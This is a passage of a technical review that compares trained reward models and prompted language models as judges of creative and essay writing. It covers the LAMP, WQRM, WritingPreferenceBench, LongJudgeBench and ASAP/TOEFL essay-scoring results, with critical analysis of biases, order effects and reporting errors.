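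The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Most fixed awkward wording, poorly structured sentences, unnecessary explanation or clichés. In one draft, a woman in her late mother's kitchen has a realisation that "settled over her like a heavy blanket". The editor replaced this with two plain sentences saying that she was alone and her mother would never come back.

Each writer also scored the paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for a draft was 7 and another's was 2, so Chakrabarty and colleagues rescaled each writer's scores to a common mean and spread before using them.

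To check that the edits were improvements, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph without knowing which was which: the draft, an expert's edit, and a language model's edit. No writer ranked a paragraph they had seen before. Across 600 rankings, the expert's edit came first 65% of the time and the draft came last 60% of the time.

The writers agreed with one another less than this might suggest. The study reports a Kendall's W of 0.505, where 1 means identical rankings. Three writers ranked each set, and random rankings by three people already give an average W of one third. If $m$ is the number of people ranking, the average correlation between two of them is

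$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{3 \times 0.505 - 1}{2} \approx 0.26$$

This means that when writers ranked three paragraphs, two writers agreed on the better of any pair roughly 60% of the time. A judge that agrees with individual writers two times in three therefore matches them about as often as another writer would.

### How WQRM works

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their judges on 1,000 of the 1,282 pairs in a larger version of LAMP. A pair can supply four training examples. Two show the model both versions side by side, once in each order, and train it to pick the edited one. The other two each show it one version alone and train it to predict that version's score.

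The best version, which Chakrabarty and colleagues simply call WQRM, uses ModernBERT-Large, a newer BERT-style encoder model. One part of it scores each paragraph from 1 to 10, and another compares the two paragraphs. Trained on both kinds of example, it averaged 74.3% on the benchmark described below.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model, with less success. Trained only to pick the better paragraph, it averaged 57.6% accuracy. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of why one paragraph was better as extra input during training raised the average to 70.2%. Training Llama to write the explanations before picking a paragraph raised it to 67.3%. Explanations helped here, unlike in LitBench, but most of the gain came from two of the test sets, Synthetic Mirror and Art or Artifice. On held-out LAMP paragraphs, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.9% with explanations as input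 and 74.1% when Llama wrote them.

### The benchmark's five test sets

The Writing Quality benchmark combines five sets of paired texts. In two of them, the labels are based on who wrote each text rather than on a comparison of the two.

| Set | Texts compared | Source of the label | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraph by an award-winning author; machine version of it | Authorship | 560 |
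| LAMP-test | Machine draft; expert's edit; machine's edit | Majority of three professional writers | 603 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* story; three machine versions | Majority of three experts | 72 |
| Style Mimic | Paragraph by an award-winning author; student's imitation | Authorship | 150 |
| LM Arena | Two chatbots' creative writing | Users' votes | 1,959 |

The overall score is a plain average of the five accuracies, so the 72 pairs in Art or Artifice count as much as the 1,959 in LM Arena. The last column of the next table leaves out Synthetic Mirror and LAMP-test. Pangram is a commercial detector of machine-written text. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it as a judge by treating the more human-looking text as the better one.

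| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | LAMP-test | Art or Artifice | Style Mimic | LM Arena | All five | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best trained version | 100.0 | 74.9 | 80.5 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 56.1 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
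| GPT-4o, five examples | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 47.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 | 53.1 |

### Taking the average apart

WQRM leads o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, by ten points across the five sets, but there are reasons to set two of them aside. Pangram scores 100% on Synthetic Mirror without assessing writing quality, so a high score there need not reflect an ability to judge it. LAMP-test comes from the same collection as WQRM's training data, and some of the same writers edited the training paragraphs and ranked the test ones, so WQRM, unlike the prompted models, had a chance to learn their preferences.

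The order reverses on the remaining three sets, where o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%. However, o3's lead is too large to be chance only on LM Arena, which has 1,959 pairs labeled by the votes of chatbot users, not by experts. The two models are level on Style Mimic. On Art or Artifice they differ on 7 of 144 judgments, counting each pair in both orders, and all the stories come from 12 story ideas. If LM Arena is also left out, o3 averages 76.5% and WQRM 74.0% on 222 distinct pairs, which are too few to tell which model is better.

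Being able to detect machine text also helps on Art or Artifice. The four versions of each story make six pairs, and three of those include the human version, so the share of pairs with a human story should be half, not the quarter that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. They also report that Pangram was almost perfect on pairs with a human story and close to guessing on the others. That would give it a score of about 75% if half the pairs included a human story and about 63% if a quarter did. Its actual score is 72.6%, which fits a half much better. The machine stories also come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first generation of Claude, whose fiction is probably easier to distinguish from a *New Yorker* story than a current model's.

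WQRM does no better than guessing on LM Arena, so its training on edited paragraphs did not help it predict crowd votes there. No judge that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested got above 60%, and they suggest that the votes may simply be noisy. But the votes are at least partly predictable. Li and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on a broad mixture of preferences to build the judge for *EnGRICH*, which later reached 65.2% on the same pairs, compared with 59.6% for the untrained Gemma.

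The choice of WQRM also slightly favours the trained judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained ten versions of their judge and used the one with the best benchmark score in their later experiments. Three of the ten had lower average scores than o3, and scores on Style Mimic ranged from 35.6% to 67.3%. Someone who trained a single judge on the same data could easily have got a worse one.

### Why GPT-4o preferred machine prose

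GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, where guessing would give 50% and reversing all of GPT-4o's choices would give 92.5%. To score so low, a judge has to tell the two kinds of text apart and consistently choose the wrong one.

The paragraphs came from fiction by award-winning authors in the *New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model summarise each one, then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a paragraph with the same content in the author's style. GPT-4o therefore had to choose between a published author's paragraph and its own in half the pairs, and between a published author's and Claude's in the other half. A bias towards its own writing can't fully explain the result, because it preferred machine prose in general. If it had always chosen its own paragraphs and guessed on the rest, it would have scored 25%. Even if it got every pair with its own writing wrong, it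 was right on at most 15% of the pairs with Claude's.

Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example of such a choice. In the original passage, the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux describes a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours, where she felt treated with contempt because her party were not chic customers. In the machine version, the narrator says that this was the moment when social class became visible to her. The judging model praised the machine version for its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. The editors who worked on LAMP tended to cut such statements as unnecessary explanation, so the model rewarded a quality that professional writers treat as a fault.

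Synthetic Mirror's labels are based on authorship, so the published paragraphs might not always be better, but other evidence supports the labels on the whole. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which machine stories were three to ten times less likely than professionals' stories to pass experts' tests. In LAMP-test, where professional writers ranked the paragraphs, every prompted judge scored below 42%, so the judges often preferred the text that the professionals ranked lower. In *StoryAlign*'s own tests on stories, existing judges were much less accurate when the better story was by a person than when all the stories were by models.

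Prompting can reduce the preference. Five examples raised GPT-4o's score on Synthetic Mirror from 7.5% to 39.5%, though adding more did not raise it further overall. o3 scored 67.7% without any examples. On LAMP-test, however, five examples raised GPT-4o's score only from 37.8% to 40.3%, and o3 scored only 41.4%. The versions in LAMP-test differ more subtly because all three start from the same machine draft.

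The source of the preference is unclear. It could be post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant and makes its prose more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training barely changed how strongly judges prefer the more predictable of two stories when length is held fixed. But post-training could still have made models favor other traits of machine prose, such as ornate phrasing.

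This preference can't affect a judge much on LitBench, because people wrote nearly all of its stories. That may be why prompted frontier models did comparatively well there and badly on the Writing Quality benchmark. The better prompted models come close to trained ones when a user wants to compare two human writers, but the choice of judge matters much more when machine text is involved.

### The case for WQRM as a judge of quality

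Leaving out Synthetic Mirror and LAMP-test may be unfair to WQRM. LAMP-test has some of the best labels in the benchmark, because professionals compared the actual texts without knowing where they came from. WQRM had never seen the test paragraphs, and telling an expert's edit from the draft is a skill that professional editors need. Prompted models lack WQRM's training, but the comparison is meant to measure that disadvantage.

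WQRM also does more than detect machine text. It reaches 72.6% on LAMP-test and 67.3% on Style Mimic, where both texts are by people, while the detector Pangram falls to 56.5% and 47.3%. WQRM was trained only on machine drafts and their edited versions, yet it ranked published authors above machine imitations almost every time. Chakrabarty and colleagues can reasonably say that it learned from the editors to recognize good prose and applied this to a new kind of writing.

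Editors remove the habits of machine prose, so a judge trained on their edits could learn simply to prefer the text that reads less like a machine's. That rule could explain some of the results, since it would do well on LAMP-test and be almost perfect on Synthetic Mirror, where the human author always wins by definition. A fair test would also need weak human writing, such as a clumsy amateur story paired with a competent machine one, where a judge following the rule would pick the amateur's. WQRM's score on Style Mimic is evidence that this rule isn't the full explanation, but GPT-4o with five examples scores exactly the same there.

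Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that WQRM has not fully learned to reward the best human writing. For a later comparison of authors and models, they retrained it with 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that students had published in prestigious magazines, each scored 7.5. The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and gave models with less detailed instructions between 4.8 and 6.6. This is weak evidence about quality because the training labels already gave award-winning authors high scores.

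### Nine writers rank the judge's choices

The best support for WQRM is a study in which professional writers judged its choices on new text. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on LAMP to edit, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers dropped any revision that WQRM scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three texts without knowing their origin: the draft, a revision picked at random, and the revision WQRM scored highest. Three writers ranked each set.

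| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| WQRM's choice | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The comparison between the two revisions is the most informative, because both came from the same editing model and differ mainly in their WQRM scores. The revision selected by score was clearly better than a random one. The writers agreed with WQRM's scores on 66% of pairs overall and on 72.2% of pairs where the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was above three points. A user can therefore rely more on a large gap and ignore a small one.

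These results show that WQRM's scores track professionals' preferences in edited machine prose. They do not show whether o3 would have chosen equally good revisions, because no prompted judge was tested. The editing models were also trained on LAMP, so their revisions probably improved the drafts in the same ways that WQRM had learned to detect.

### Whole stories

Xia and colleagues tested WQRM on whole stories, and it did no better than guessing. Each of their 1,133 test items has four stories for the same premise, and the judge has to pick the best, so guessing is right 25% of the time. WQRM was right 24.0% of the time and GPT-4o 66.3%. Xia and colleagues also trained two judges on about 100,000 pairs of stories. StoryReward-Qwen, built from Qwen3 8B, reached 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3 8B when only prompted. The other judge, built from Llama 3.1 8B, reached 61.4%, less than GPT-4o.

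Training on story preferences thus beat prompting again, but only with one of the two base models, and the labels make the figures hard to interpret. Four language models scored the stories. People then checked the models' majority choice, and ranked the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. The labels therefore probably reflect some of the models' preferences, which would help a prompted judge such as GPT-4o. It would also help StoryReward, since a language model chose the winner in roughly half of its training pairs.

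Xia and colleagues also ran a test that relied only on people's rankings. For each of about 100 premises, human annotators ranked 16 machine-written stories, and each judge picked one as the best. StoryReward's pick was worse than the competing reward model's pick less than 30% of the time. This makes it unlikely that StoryReward had only learned to imitate other models, but the test did not compare it with prompted frontier models.

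The mixed labels may have lowered WQRM's score somewhat, but a judge that could tell better stories from worse ones should still have beaten random guessing. WQRM was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words in which an editor had fixed the sentences. That training seems to have taught it little about which of four fluent stories has the best plot or characters.

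## How well do general reward models and newer frontier models judge creative writing?

Most reward models learn from preferences between chatbot answers, but developers also use them to judge stories and poems. On creative writing, reward models that output a single number agree with trained annotators only slightly more often than chance. Prompted frontier models do a little better on average, and the best of them agree with the annotators on about two-thirds of pairs. One small generative reward model reportedly reached 81.8%, but nobody has explained that figure well, and the results it comes from show signs of errors.

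### A test without obvious mistakes

WritingPreferenceBench tests whether a judge can recognise creative quality when neither text in a pair has an obvious fault. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres. Researchers at ByteDance and M-A-P, an open research community, published it in *Beyond Correctness* in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests, and the instructors checked them. Twenty models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, then wrote five responses to each request. Software discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven annotators trained for eight hours and then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant publishable, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. A pair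 of responses entered the benchmark only if their scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

The benchmark covers much more than literary writing. Based on the published percentages, the English pairs include 321 of fiction, 242 of functional documents such as meeting minutes and product manuals, 227 of promotional texts, and 25 of poems. The pairs are also only loosely matched for length. Among the English texts, the standard deviation in length is 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones, and these would be nearly equal if the pairs were closely matched. A judge's bias toward longer or shorter texts could therefore raise or lower its score.

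### Results on the 1,800 pairs

The researchers tested four scalar reward models, three generative ones and 14 prompted models. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the annotators, overall and for fiction alone.

| Judge | English | Chinese | English fiction | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar reward models** | | | | |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 55.6 | 62.9 | 55.9 |
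| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| AceMath-7B | 46.8 | 53.5 | 33.9 | 54.9 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 53.3 |
| **Generative reward models** | | | | |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 71.7 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 | 57.4 | 56.5 |
| **Prompted models** | | | | |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 79.7 |
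| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 61.0 | 56.0 | 60.1 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 40.8 | 61.6 |
| o3 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 |
| Average of all 14 prompted models | 55.5 | 52.0 | 53.2 | 65.7 |

Across both languages, the paper reports a mean of 52.7% for the scalar models and 53.9% for the prompted ones. It calls both indistinguishable from guessing, which is misleading because the means combine very different judges. A judge that guessed on the 1,200 English pairs would rarely score above 53%, but nine of the 14 prompted models and RM-Mistral-7B did. On the Chinese pairs, o3 disagreed with the annotators 58% of the time, too often to be chance.

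Prompted models did best on Chinese fiction, where they averaged 65.7% and the top two reached about 80%, while no scalar model got above 56%. Chinese pairs have a wider gap in quality, with a median score of 3 for the preferred text and 1 for the other, compared with 3 and 2 in English. That may help explain the prompted models' high scores on Chinese fiction, but across all genres they did slightly worse in Chinese than in English.

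### The model that scored 81.8%

The researchers conclude that generative reward models succeed because they reason before they choose. The evidence is mostly one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 81.8%. It belongs to RM-R1, a family of open reward models that write out their reasoning and then pick a text. The other two members reason in the same way but score 56.8% and 62.5% in English, below both Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so reasoning alone can't explain the 81.8%.

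The results also appear to contain mistakes. AceMath, an Nvidia reward model for mathematics, and Skywork's much larger 27-billion-parameter model have the same English score in seven of the eight genres. They differ by one point in the eighth, yet their averages are identical. Their Chinese scores differ, so somebody probably copied one English row over the other. The paper gives the best Chinese score for a generative model as 64.5% in one place and 73.3% in another. Its discussion puts the best bilingual reward model at 62.5%, which would leave out RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

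One of that model's own figures also looks wrong. Its reported score on English scripts is 85.9%, but the other judges' percentages imply that there were 23 such pairs, so the nearest possible scores are 82.6% and 87.0%. The description of the tests also doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders. If the preferred text usually came first, a judge that favours the first text would score very well. None of this proves that the 81.8% is wrong, but someone should repeat the test independently before anyone uses the result to choose a judge.

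RM-R1 stands out much less on other writing. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter version, which agreed with Reddit voters on 65.1% of LitBench's story pairs and with chatbot users' votes on creative writing 58.9% of the time. Gemma 3 12B, given only instructions, did slightly better on both.

UltraRM-13B, a scalar model, scored highest on LitBench of the six public reward models in those experiments, with 69.8%. It also scored lowest of the six on RM-Bench, which is largely mathematics and code, with 57.2% compared with 81.1% for RM-R1. A reward model's results on general tests are therefore a poor guide to how well it judges stories.

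### Swings between genres

*Beyond Correctness* stresses that each judge's accuracy varies widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 80.0% on English poetry but 34.8% on English scripts. The researchers take this variation as evidence that the models rely on shallow rules that work in one genre and fail in another.

Some of these swings come from tiny samples. The scores for Chinese poetry range from 18.2% to 90.0%, but they imply only about 11 pairs, so 18.2% is 2 out of 11. A judge guessing at random would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about 6.5% of the time, so one or two such results among 21 judges would be unsurprising. The paper reports at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but its average of 35.3 pairs across 51 categories gives a total of 1,800, so the average must cover both languages together.

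The larger genres show a more serious problem. On about 118 pairs of Chinese promotional writing, all 14 prompted models scored below 50%, with an average of 37.5%. The same models averaged 65.7% on about 172 pairs of Chinese fiction. The models seem to share a bias that agrees with the annotators' preferences in fiction and conflicts with them in advertising. If their errors were random, some models would have done well on the promotional texts and others badly. A majority vote among several models would preserve a shared bias.

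### Newer models on the same pairs

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer models on 263 of these pairs, drawn from both languages. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, also includes research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. They showed the models every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They tested only prompted models, so they didn't check the result for RM-R1.

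The averaging makes it possible to separate two kinds of failure. If a judge picks whichever text comes first, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on that pair. Let $a$ be the judge's overall accuracy and $s$ the share of pairs where its choice depends on the order. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs is then

$$c = \frac{a - s/2}{1 - s}$$

For GPT-5.2, $a$ is 0.527 and $s$ is 0.46, so the formula gives 0.297 / 0.54, or 0.55. The last column of the table shows the result for each judge. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the judge always gave a usable answer.

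| Judge | Accuracy, plain instructions | Accuracy, with rubric | Pairs where order decided | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
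| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

Newer and more capable models weren't consistently better judges. With plain instructions, GPT-5.2 did no better than chance, with a margin of error of about five points, and Qwen3 32B, an open model, clearly beat it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 had similar overall scores, but DeepSeek's choice usually depended on the order of the two texts. When it didn't, DeepSeek was right about 72% of the time. Kimi nearly always made the same choice in either order, but was right only slightly more often than chance. A user could improve results from a judge like DeepSeek by keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is reversed, though this would leave most pairs without a verdict.

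Rubrics made almost no difference to how well the models judged creative writing. Average agreement across the eight set-ups was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. GPT-5.2 was the exception, gaining 4.6 points. On one set of research reports, by contrast, rubrics raised average agreement from 54.8% to 70.8%. A judge can use a rubric to check whether a report covers its subject, follows the request and reads clearly, but when a rubric rewards originality, the judge still has to decide what counts as original.

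The later study's results also suggest that the prompt or the order of the texts lowered some of the scores in *Beyond Correctness*. In that paper, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 46.4% in English and 50.5% in Chinese. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 61.6% in the later study, on pairs from the same collection. The gap is large, though the two models aren't identical and the later sample is small.

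### Evidence from other stories and advertising ideas

Prompted frontier models scored in a similar range in tests on other material. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) compared models' judgments of stories with expert annotations. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts 60.0% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%, and a scalar reward model 54.1%. A 32-billion-parameter generative judge that the researchers trained to evaluate stories agreed with them 68.3% of the time.

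Agreement between a judge and people can be low because the judge is poor or because people disagree among themselves. Both seem to apply in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where seven people and a panel of prompted judges compared 60 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by a related model without reasoning training. People preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60.0% to 62.9% of the time, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 used. They preferred DeepSeek-R1's stories to DeepSeek-V3's 42.9% of the time.

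The human annotators barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070), so no judge could have matched all of them. The prompted panel still favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs. A developer who relied on the panel would conclude that reasoning models write far better stories, but the annotators were split over GPT-5 and tended to prefer the non-reasoning model for DeepSeek.

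Advertising professionals and prompted judges also rank models differently. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare ideas of up to 50 words for well-known brands. Their 11,012 comparisons produced a ranking of the 16 models that had written the ideas. The researchers then had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the same pairs, each with three sets of instructions. The correlation between a judge's ranking and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. The judges often put o3 near the top, while the professionals put it in the middle.

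This agreement is weak partly because the professionals' own ranking is uncertain. Even the best model beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Within each of the three types of task, a model appeared in roughly 460 comparisons, which gives its win rate a margin of error of more than four percentage points either way. Most win rates lay between 45% and 55%, so another group of professionals might well have ranked the middle models differently. Bhat and colleagues are still right to warn against choosing a model on a prompted judge's ranking alone, because changing the judge or its instructions also changed the order of the models.

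### WritingBench's trained critic

WritingBench scores writing with a judge that its developers fine-tuned for the purpose. The benchmark has 1,000 requests in six areas, from academic writing and law to literature and advertising. A model writes criteria for each request, and the judge scores the response against them, so a legal document and a short story don't have to share one fixed rubric.

*UniCreative* reports the critic's scores for a range of writing models, converted to a scale of 100. The critic scores o3 at 85.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 78.5 and GPT-4o at 75.5. Qwen3 8B scores 77.1 before the UniCreative team's training and 82.4 after it, both above GPT-4o. No human ratings accompany these scores, so we can't tell from them whether readers would also prefer the small model's writing. Only about a sixth of the areas are literary, and a critic could be good at checking the format of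 a business report without being good at judging fiction.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Several studies attribute gains or losses in a judge's accuracy to written reasoning, but most compare models that also differ in other ways. In *Beyond Correctness*, the RM-R1 models and the scalar models have different base models and training. Among the prompted models, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was 0.08. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode, scored 68.7% in English, compared with 61.0% for Claude Opus 4 with thinking. The prompt asked every model to justify its choice, so even this doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

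In *Rewarding Creativity*, a generative judge outperformed the scalar model. The comparison shows that the judge's whole training method worked, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of explicit reasoning, which the paper credits for the lead. The judge was trained in two stages, and the second stage alone, which used reinforcement learning, added 4.9 to 6.3 points, depending on model size. Size doesn't explain the lead, because the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, still reached 64.5%.

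Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Qwen3 32B with its thinking mode on and off. On the creative pairs, thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points with plain instructions and by 3.0 with a rubric. The 2.3-point gain is 12 of 526 judgments, small enough to be chance. Thinking also made the model's choice depend on the order of the texts slightly more often. Over the whole benchmark, thinking lowered the average from 57.6% to 52.5%.

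Reasoning helps much more on tasks where a judge can find a definite error. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without thinking on a multilingual test of chatbot answers, and thinking raised the score from 75.6 to 84.5.

For trained judges, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on what kind they learn to write. LitBench's judge imitated GPT-4.1's reasoning and did worse than judges that gave only a verdict. Li and colleagues trained models to imitate critiques written by people and saw a similar drop on LitBench, of about three points for Gemma 3 12B and two for a smaller Qwen3 model. However, the critiques came from a general collection, so the unfamiliar subject may have caused the drop. The same training made both models one or two points more accurate at predicting chatbot users' votes on creative writing.

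Rewarding the models for correct verdicts changed their LitBench scores by less than a point. Li and colleagues then added a second model that checked each critique for the points a human critic would make and helped the judge revise some of its failed attempts during training. The full method raised scores by two or three points over the untrained models. Removing only the reward for good critiques eliminated nearly all of Gemma's gain, so better reasoning improved the verdicts a little.

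*UniCreative* reports a more impressive result for a judge that lists criteria for the request before it chooses. After training on LitBench, its version of Qwen3 8B reached 80.7%, compared with 68.8% for the same model without training and about 78% for LitBench's own best judges. The researchers didn't train a version without the criteria, so the gain may come entirely from training on the story preferences. In one place they describe the 80.7% as agreement with other companies' models, but their scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 match LitBench's results against Reddit votes, which suggests that the votes were the standard.

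*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cautions against concluding from LitBench that thinking makes a judge unsuitable for creative writing. It used judges with and without thinking to train writing models, but measured the results with another Qwen3 judge, which answers without thinking. Its experiments therefore can't show which kind of judge agrees better with readers.

The choice of training data has mattered more than written reasoning so far. Training on story preferences raised small open models' scores on LitBench by 12 to 25 points. Written reasoning has lowered scores there by as much as six points and raised them by at most two or three.

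## How do trained judges cope with new tasks, rubrics and writers?

Fine-tuned judges agree less with people on material unlike their training data, and the size of the drop depends on what has changed. On ASAP essays, judges trained on other writing tasks score 0.06 to 0.13 lower in QWK than judges trained on the same task. With a drop that large, a prompted model can match them if it compares essays with one another. Some judges from 2023 failed almost completely when asked for a kind of verdict they hadn't been trained to give.

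Researchers call a mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. For a judge of writing, the shift may come from a new writing task, a new rubric or form of verdict, a new group of writers, or texts by newer language models. A prompted judge has no graded training examples to go out of date, but its scores depend heavily on the prompt.

### New writing tasks

Most of the trained judges that did well on student essays had been trained on essays from the same task. To test a judge on a new task, researchers train it on seven of ASAP's eight tasks, test it on the eighth, and repeat this for each task. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) compares two judges trained this way with prompted models and with judges trained on the task they were tested on, all scoring the same tenth of the essays.

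| Judge | Graded essays it learned from | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| NPCR | same task | 0.792 |
| RoBERTa | same task | 0.743 |
| BERT | same task | 0.740 |
| PAES | the other seven tasks | 0.678 |
| PMAES | the other seven tasks | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing pairs | none | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), comparing pairs | none | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), scoring directly | none | 0.509 |
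| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring directly | none | 0.194 |

The judges in the two groups also differ in design, so the new task doesn't explain the whole drop from the first group to the second. Shibata and Miyamura also had to train PMAES in smaller batches than its developers did, which may have lowered its score. Still, both judges beat GPT-4o's direct scores by about 0.15 or more on tasks they weren't trained on. They also scored higher than the 0.562 that Jin and colleagues got from GPT-5.5 in 2026, though on a different sample of ASAP essays.

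The prompted models did much better when they compared essays. In Shibata and Miyamura's method, the model reads the rubric and two essays, explains its reasoning, and picks the better essay or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, and a pair counts as a tie if the two answers conflict. (GPT-4o's answer changed with the order for about 10% of ASAP pairs.) A small neural network then learns from 5,000 sampled pairs to give each essay a number, $s$, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which essay the model preferred. Finally, a formula stretches these numbers over the task's scale:

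$$\hat{y} = y_{\min} + (y_{\max} - y_{\min})\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The essay with the lowest number gets the lowest score on the scale and the essay with the highest number gets the top score, so the model doesn't need to have learned the scale. The gain from 0.194 to 0.670 for the same Llama model suggests that it could already tell better essays from worse ones. But the method needs essays from both ends of the scale. If a teacher used it on thirty competent essays, at least one would get the lowest possible score.

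ASAP is also a fairly easy test of how judges handle new tasks. Most kinds of writing appear more than once among its eight tasks, as the list in *Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025) shows, so a judge trained on seven has usually seen one similar to the eighth. Some papers make the test even easier. *Activations as Features* (2025) holds out one task at a time and trains a separate probe on each of a language model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. It then reports the score of the head that did best on the test essays. A school with a new task and no graded essays couldn't know which head to choose, so it should expect a lower score.

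WQRM went through a bigger change, from edited paragraphs to whole stories, and did no better than guessing.

### New topics in the same exam

The best evidence that a trained judge can handle new topics comes from Gayed's fine-tuned Gemma, which was trained on two TOEFL tasks but none of the eight in TOEFL11. Its QWK ranged from 0.677 to 0.730 across those eight. Two of them had topics close to the training topics, but its QWK was only slightly higher on these (0.716) than on the other six (0.698). It seems to have learned how raters apply the TOEFL rubric rather than what a good essay on a particular subject contains.

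All ten tasks, however, ask the writer to agree or disagree with a general statement, and raters score the essays with the same rubric. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would grade a story or a summary. It's also hard to tell how much worse the judge did because the topics were new. The fine-tuned GPT models that did better on TOEFL11 had been trained on its eight tasks, but they had also been trained on nearly seven times as many essays as the judge.

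Prompted models came close to Gemma here too when they compared essays. On 1,100 TOEFL11 essays, Shibata and Miyamura's method gave a QWK of 0.645 with GPT-4o and 0.658 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, compared with Gemma's 0.702 on the whole collection. With direct scoring, GPT-4o reached only 0.238, possibly because the models received the rubric for a different English test, IELTS, as in earlier studies. The wrong rubric would hurt a judge more when it has to pick a level than when it only has to pick the better essay. Both GPT models date from 2024, so a current frontier model might match Gemma.

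### New rubrics and forms of verdict

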